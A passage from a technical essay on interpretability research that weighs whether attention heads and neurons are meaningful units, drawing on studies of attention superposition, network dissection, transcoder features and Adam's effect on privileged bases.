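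Some computations are less widely spread. Query subcomponent 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when "it", "there" or "here" appears shortly before in the text. It interacts with one key subcomponent for "it" and another mainly for "there", which helps the model recognise constructions such as "there is a problem". These interactions occur mostly in one head, less in a second, and hardly at all in the other four.

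### Does the method create the spreading?

Every subcomponent of the joined query matrix has a slice in every head by construction, so finding weight in several heads is not surprising in itself. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call the weight norms weak evidence. The method can also combine largely unrelated parts of different heads.

Suppose each of the six heads reads the same direction v for its own purpose. On its own, head h's part of the query matrix is v(u^h)^T. Placed side by side, the six parts become

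v (u^1, u^2, u^3, u^4, u^5, u^6)^T

which still has rank one. If they all matter on the same tokens, the method can represent them as one important subcomponent instead of six, and its penalties favour doing so. A subcomponent that crosses heads therefore shows that the heads read the same input direction at the same time, but they may use it for different things.

This is especially concerning for subcomponent 316, because it is important almost everywhere. It may read something that hardly changes from token to token, such as the average of the residual stream. Each head could combine this nearly constant signal with RoPE to set how strongly it attends at each distance, and the method would still group all the heads' separate settings into one subcomponent.

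The length of a slice is also a poor guide to where a computation happens. We can multiply one head's queries by 10 and divide its keys by 10 without changing its attention scores. This makes the head's slice of every query subcomponent ten times as long and its slice of every key subcomponent a tenth as long. A slice of zero stays zero, but comparing the lengths of nonzero slices between heads means little. The interaction between a query slice and a key slice doesn't change, so it is the better measure.

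Those interactions are harder to explain as a product of the method. The slices of subcomponents 316 and 329 could have produced a different distance preference in each head, or none, but several heads attend more to recent tokens. The removal experiment also indicates that these heads get this preference from a shared input direction, although they could have got it from six different ones.

Subcomponent 308 is also reassuring because it shows that the method can attribute a computation mostly to one or two heads when those heads do most of the computing. An earlier version of the method recovered induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy task. A fuller check would be to apply the current method to a larger trained model in which researchers had confined known computations to single heads, and count how often it attributed them to several heads.

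### Limits of the decomposition

The importance estimates are only partly reliable. The original model's average loss on new text was 2.71, and keeping only the important subcomponents raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model reached losses that low after 8% to 12% of its training computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for harmful ways to remove subcomponents that the method had labelled unimportant. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160 steps. If the original model were certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.83 would mean the altered model gave that token a probability of 0.44, and a divergence of 25 would mean a probability of less than one in ten billion.

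A carefully chosen combination of the "unimportant" subcomponents can ruin the output. The researchers say that the decomposition is not robust to 160 steps or more, though they add that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. This matters for spread computations, whose parts may each be small, because a penalty on the number of important parts could lead the method to miss them.

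The effect of removing subcomponent 316 is less exposed to this problem, because it is measured by taking a known matrix out of the model's weights and recording the change in attention. That measurement doesn't require the importance estimates to be right elsewhere. But the analysis covers only three behaviours in one layer of a very small language model, and two of them involve the same nearly constant subcomponent. We can't infer from it what proportion of attention computations cross heads, even in that model.

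### From "significant evidence" to "no confirmed example"

Anthropic's assessment has become more cautious. In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they had found "significant evidence of attention superposition" and were more confident that it exists across both heads and layers. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, again including Jermyn, wrote that they suspected some attentional features were spread across heads but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

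The two statements can both be true. The 2025 evidence was a comparison of averages over thousands of features, and it suggested that allowing features to cross heads describes a layer better. In the 2026 statement, Luger and colleagues want a single worked case of a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. The earlier comparison couldn't have met this higher standard because it never isolated such a behaviour.

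They also explain why one promising candidate fails. Several heads in a Claude model jointly determine when to break a line, and their combined behaviour is complex. But each head is interpretable by itself, so studying them separately would not mislead. The combination is closer to a set of specialised functions than to a single rule hidden across several heads.

By this standard, the previous-token behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues found doesn't qualify either. One head shows it clearly and others more weakly, so a researcher can see it without combining them. The "you" unit in Lorsa also fails, because both of its heads are recognisable induction heads. The heads share work in both cases, but not in a way that would make it a mistake to study one head at a time.

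Some of the disagreement is about what "attention superposition" means. He et al. say that a unit is in attention superposition if it is spread across several heads. Bushnaq et al. use the term only when a layer distributes computations across heads and there are more computations than heads. They note that computations can be distributed across heads without meeting this condition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* also distinguishes between a behaviour that two heads produce by playing different roles and a feature that is itself spread over both heads.

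### Shared, redundant or superposed

Removing a head has different effects depending on whether the heads are redundant, split a computation between them, or are in superposition. Suppose a behaviour succeeds if the right answer gets at least 4 points. If two heads each contribute 5, they are redundant, and the behaviour survives the loss of either. If they each contribute 2.5, the computation is distributed between them, and the behaviour fails when either is removed. If the heads are in superposition, they also share other features, so removing one damages several behaviours at once. Even with both heads present, each feature interferes somewhat with the others.

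Whether heads count as redundant or as sharing a computation depends on the score the behaviour needs. If it needed only 2 points, it would survive the loss of either head that contributes 2.5, and those heads would look redundant. A removal test should therefore measure how much the score falls as well as whether the model still gives the right answer.

Removing subcomponent 316 doesn't show whether the heads are redundant, because it removes the slices in all six heads at once. Removing the slices one head at a time would show whether the other heads could make up for the missing slice. For now, the best evidence against simple redundancy is that the heads read from mostly different subspaces.

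Other evidence suggests that redundancy is common for copying. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes models trained further so that their heads attend to fewer tokens. In versions of GPT-2 and OLMo, this training substantially reduced the number of heads needed to account for 90% of the model's behaviour on a copying task. If a layer had spread copying over many heads because it had too few of them, we might expect separating the computation to take more heads. However, the extra training changes the weights, so the result shows that the model can copy with fewer heads but doesn't show that the original heads were interchangeable.

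Superposition is the hardest to establish, because it requires a count of features. Lorsa has thousands of units in a layer where Pythia-160M has 12 heads, but this is weak evidence for superposition. A head with 64 dimensions can fit 64 rank-one units that write in perpendicular directions, so 12 heads can fit 768 without interference. The total is also much lower if broad copying counts as one feature rather than as hundreds of rank-one units.

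Luger and colleagues also point out that a head can have several jobs without being in superposition, if it writes the results of unrelated behaviours in different directions and later layers can distinguish those results using only that head's output. They haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head, even though its three behaviours are unusually easy to separate.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) confirms that heads mix behaviours. It reports a census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, based on text from four novels. Excluding attention on resting tokens, the median head's most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention, and a third of the heads carried half of all such attention. These figures measure where heads attend, not what they write, so they can't show whether heads that perform the same operation duplicate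 each other, work together or are unrelated.

A superposed feature may also be hard to find with the usual methods. Luger and colleagues suggest looking for a feature hidden in the weak attention of many heads, each of which appears to have a clear function when it attends strongly. Researchers usually begin with the examples where a head attends most strongly, and the hidden feature would hardly appear in those. To find it, they would have to start from the behaviour, add up the small contributions of all the heads, and check that the total explains something no single head does.

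## The same dispute over neurons

Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether single neurons are meaningful units. The dispute resembles the one over heads because a neuron, like a head, has its own nonlinearity. The evidence suggests that neurons are better units than random directions, but that many of them have several meanings. Heads differ from neurons in size, in number and in how their nonlinearity works, so only some of the lessons apply to heads.

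### Random directions and rotated networks

A common way to interpret a neuron is to look at the inputs that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested whether this method reveals anything special about neurons. They found the held-out images x with the largest values of φ(x) · v, where φ(x) is a layer's activation vector. If v has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, this value is the activation of a single neuron. They also tried random directions v.

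Szegedy and colleagues studied a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early image classifier. They found that the images that most strongly activated a random direction had as much in common as the images that most strongly activated a single neuron. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, rather than in individual neurons.

They made this comparison by eye, using only the images with the highest activations. Images that look alike produce similar activations, so the most extreme images in any direction tend to resemble each other. The test couldn't show how a neuron or a random direction behaves on the other images.

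Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual comparison with a measurement. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials and objects. For each of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, they found the image regions that produced the top 0.5% of its activations and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either set of regions. They called a unit a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04, then counted how many different concepts had a detector.

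They then rotated the layer's 256 coordinates at random. The next layer could undo the rotation, so the rotated network could classify images exactly as before. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant fall in both networks tested.

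So the neurons matched human concepts much better than random directions in the same space did. But the threshold for calling a unit a "detector" was low. If a unit's region and a concept's region are the same size, they need to share only about 8% of their area to score 0.04, so a detector could respond mostly to other things. Bau and colleagues say that their qualitative results didn't depend on the threshold, which supports the comparison with random directions but doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

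### Neurons with one meaning and neurons with several

*Toy Models of Superposition* explained how both findings could be true, because the activation function pushes features to align with neurons while superposition works against that alignment. In one of the toy models, some neurons in a layer had a single meaning and others had several. Elhage and colleagues report the same mixture in the image classifier InceptionV1, and note that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic.

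All the neurons in a layer have the same activation function, so the difference between neurons with one meaning and neurons with several must come from what the network learned. Structural privilege is therefore not enough for functional privilege.

Clean neurons seemed to be rare in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 describe all 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4's short descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, or less than 2%. Some of the failures may reflect the limits of GPT-4 or of short descriptions.

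*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first released in 2024, compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When the researchers inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Results like these led many researchers to study learned features instead of neurons.

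### Special coordinates without a special architecture

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimiser caused the extreme values in some residual-stream coordinates. Further experiments in their 2023 study support this and count against rounding errors as an alternative explanation.

Two models were trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both learned about as well as an ordinary model, and in both the residual stream's own coordinates no longer stood out for their extreme values. In the model with one shared rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers' weight matrices use. In the model with different rotations, they almost disappeared.

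The special coordinates therefore follow the axes in which the model stores its weights, and the effect seems to build up when all the layers use the same axes. We would expect this if Adam is the cause, because Adam divides the update to each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient.

Suppose two weights have a gradient of (3, 1). Gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, but Adam's first step changes both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), and Adam changes only the first coordinate. Its step now points in the same direction as gradient descent's. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* makes the general point that if we rotate a network's parameters, train it and undo the rotation, gradient descent produces the same model as without the rotation,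 but Adam produces a different one.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested the explanation with a variant of Adam called OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before calculating their typical sizes. This almost eliminated the extreme values, which is good evidence that Adam's use of particular axes causes them.

Adam may also work better with the standard axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of their parameters, and worse still when the rotations mixed more of the parameters. The rotations in the 2023 study did no lasting harm, but they affected only the connections to the residual stream.

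Adam also depends on the choice of axes inside attention heads, where queries and keys can be rotated together without changing what the head computes. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair initially computed the same function, but one had rotated queries and keys. They stayed the same to within rounding error when trained with gradient descent, but differed after one step with Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the difference between their QK circuits was 56% as large as the circuits themselves.

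The choice of coordinates didn't affect what the heads computed at the start, but it did affect what they learned. This doesn't mean the coordinates acquired meanings.

A subspace that Song, Xu and Zhong found in induction heads shows more clearly that structural privilege isn't necessary for functional privilege either. Copying depended heavily on this subspace, although nothing in the architecture singles it out.

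### The return of the neuron

Neurons have recently done better in comparisons with learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that account for how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". They tested each set by replacing the activations of all other units with their averages and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

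Arora and colleagues compared the neurons in the MLP layers, taken immediately after the activation function, with the coordinates of each layer's output, taken after a further matrix has mixed the neurons together. The sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good sets of output coordinates. The researchers suggest this is because the activation function gives the neurons a privileged basis. With a better method for choosing units, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

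The comparison is less clean than Bau and colleagues' rotation, because each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates. Rotating the neuron activations at random and repeating the search would keep the number of coordinates the same. The neurons in a small circuit also don't need to have single meanings, since a neuron that helps choose verbs could do something else in other texts.

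Still, some neurons had a clear effect across many examples. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by changing one neuron's activation.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied 13 transcoders trained on MLP layers and found that many of the learned features are close copies of neurons. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of one neuron. In late layers, neuron features typically made up around half or more of all feature activations. In the Gemma 3 models, their share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. In early layers, their share was often close to zero.

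This is compatible with the finding that most features in Claude 3 Sonnet had no matching neuron. Neuron features are usually a minority of the features in a transcoder, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. The Claude features also came from the residual stream. Many layers contribute to that stream, so we expect fewer matches there.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features twice from different random starts, about 9,800 features appeared both times, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In a transcoder with a million features, 22,000 appeared both times, and a little under half of those were neuron features.

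The researchers also compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the MLP layer and the transcoder. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did the neuron features alone, while the other features together scored only about 0.05. This test gives neuron features an advantage, because a copy of a neuron responds to small changes as that neuron does. Still, the other features did not match the layer even jointly, which they could have done without copying any neuron.

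Learned features still have some advantages. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were noticeably harder to interpret across the full range of activations. This is a reason to be wary of methods that use only top examples, as Szegedy and colleagues' did. Transcoders also had features for specific two-word phrases. The best feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron's almost never did.

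In another case, Gemma represented "red" with three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons had clearer meanings. Even the successful comparisons treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. A neuron's activation in these models can have either sign because it is the product of two numbers.

A model's architecture can make its neurons easier to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model that sets all but the largest activations to zero. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 random neurons, then used it to predict whether the neuron would be active in new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This was 43% better than for an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies an accuracy of about 61% for that model. Both models have a nonlinearity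 that fixes the axes, so the type of nonlinearity also seems to matter.

### How heads differ from neurons

Anthropic's researchers first proposed attention head superposition in 2023 by analogy with neurons. One weakness of the analogy is that an activation function such as a ReLU acts on one number, while a softmax acts on a row of competing scores. A neuron's output depends only on its own input, but how strongly a head responds to a pair of tokens also depends on the rest of the text.

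A neuron can also be silent, which lets rare features share it with little interference. A head can be nearly silent only by attending to a resting token, so rare behaviours usually need such a token to share a head.

A layer also has far fewer heads than neurons. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. If a layer needs 13 unrelated attention rules, at least one head must have several jobs or contribute to a shared computation. We should therefore expect some polysemantic heads even in a layer that does fairly few things.

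### Polysemanticity without superposition

Luger and colleagues argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition but a neuron can't. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so its output alone doesn't show which of its meanings applies, whereas a head can write its results in different directions.

Suppose a neuron writes along the direction (1, 1) and has an activation of 3 for both the second part of a year and the second part of a long word. It adds (3, 3) to the residual stream in both cases, so no later component can distinguish them from this vector alone. A head of dimension two can add (3, 0) for years and (0, 3) for words. The dot product of its output with (1, 0) is 3 for years and 0 for words, so a later component can distinguish them without using any other head.

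A second neuron that responds to words and line breaks could resolve the ambiguity. Years would then activate only the first neuron, line breaks only the second, and words both. Three features would share two neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

The claim about neurons is slightly too strong, however. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition if there are no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with them. For example, suppose features a and b are never negative, and two neurons have these activations:

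n_1 = 2a + b,  n_2 = a + 2b

Both neurons respond to both features. Their activations are never negative, so a ReLU doesn't change them, and the next layer can recover a exactly as (2n_1 − n_2)/3. There are two features and two neurons, so nothing is in superposition. Luger and colleagues are still right that a later component needs the second neuron to tell the two features apart.

That also has an exception. A neuron whose activation can be positive or negative could write (3, 3) for years and (−3, −3) for words, and a later ReLU could distinguish them. This is superposition, because two features share one dimension, but it doesn't require another neuron.

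Heads and neurons still differ in capacity. A neuron outputs one number, so only its sign and size can distinguish the neuron's meanings, while a head of dimension 64 can use 64 perpendicular directions. Finding several functions in a head is therefore weaker evidence of superposition than finding several meanings in a neuron.

Separate directions help only if they stay distinguishable in the residual stream. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small can together write to all 768 dimensions, and every other layer writes to the same residual stream. Even if a head's results are completely separate in its own output, they could get mixed up with what other components write. To find out whether a head's polysemanticity involves superposition, we would have to check what later layers can read.

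### Comparing heads with random subspaces

Bau and colleagues' rotation test has a natural counterpart for heads. At each position, the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small produce 12 vectors of 64 numbers, which we can join into one vector z of 768 numbers. We can multiply z by a random rotation R and divide the result into 12 new blocks of 64. If we also replace the output matrix W_O by R^T W_O, the layer's output stays the same:

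z R R^T W_O = z W_O

Each new block is a random 64-dimensional subspace of the joined head outputs. If heads are functionally privileged, they should be better units than these blocks. The rotation has to mix different heads, because rotating the coordinates inside each head would leave the 12 subspaces unchanged.

Comparing attention patterns would unfairly favor heads, because each head has its own softmax, while a random block combines outputs from all 12 heads and so has no single attention pattern. A fairer test would replace one head or random block at a time with its average value and measure how much performance drops on many different tasks. If each head has its own function, replacing a head should greatly reduce performance on a few tasks. Replacing a random block should slightly reduce performance on many, because a random 64-dimensional subspace contains on average only a twelfth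 of the squared length of any given vector.

The test would need standard coordinates. Otherwise, one could enlarge one head's values and shrink its rows of W_O to match, which would leave the model unchanged but make that head dominate z and all the random blocks. One solution is to choose each head's value coordinates so that its rows of W_O are perpendicular and have length one. The length of each head's part of z then equals the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream.

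An untrained copy of the model would be a useful second control. Heads with random weights already differ somewhat in where they attend and what they write, so they might beat random blocks before any training. Only an advantage that grows with training would be evidence of functional privilege.

Existing studies come close to this test but don't settle the question. Elhelo and Geva compared removing heads that seemed to perform a task with removing random other heads. This shows that particular heads matter, but not that a head is a better unit than a random subspace of the same size. Luger and colleagues' case studies don't include a comparison with random subspaces. He, Wang and colleagues found that about half of their learned attention units came almost entirely from single heads. This is more encouraging for the view that heads are privileged, because we wouldn't expect a unit to fit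 inside one random block.

Comparing heads only with random subspaces would also be an undemanding test. AlexNet's neurons passed the equivalent test, although many may have had several meanings, and transcoder features are clearer than neurons for some concepts. A stronger test would also compare heads with subspaces chosen to separate behaviours as cleanly as possible, and check on new text that the separation holds. If those subspaces crossed the boundaries between heads and did much better than the heads, the heads would be better than chance but not the best units.
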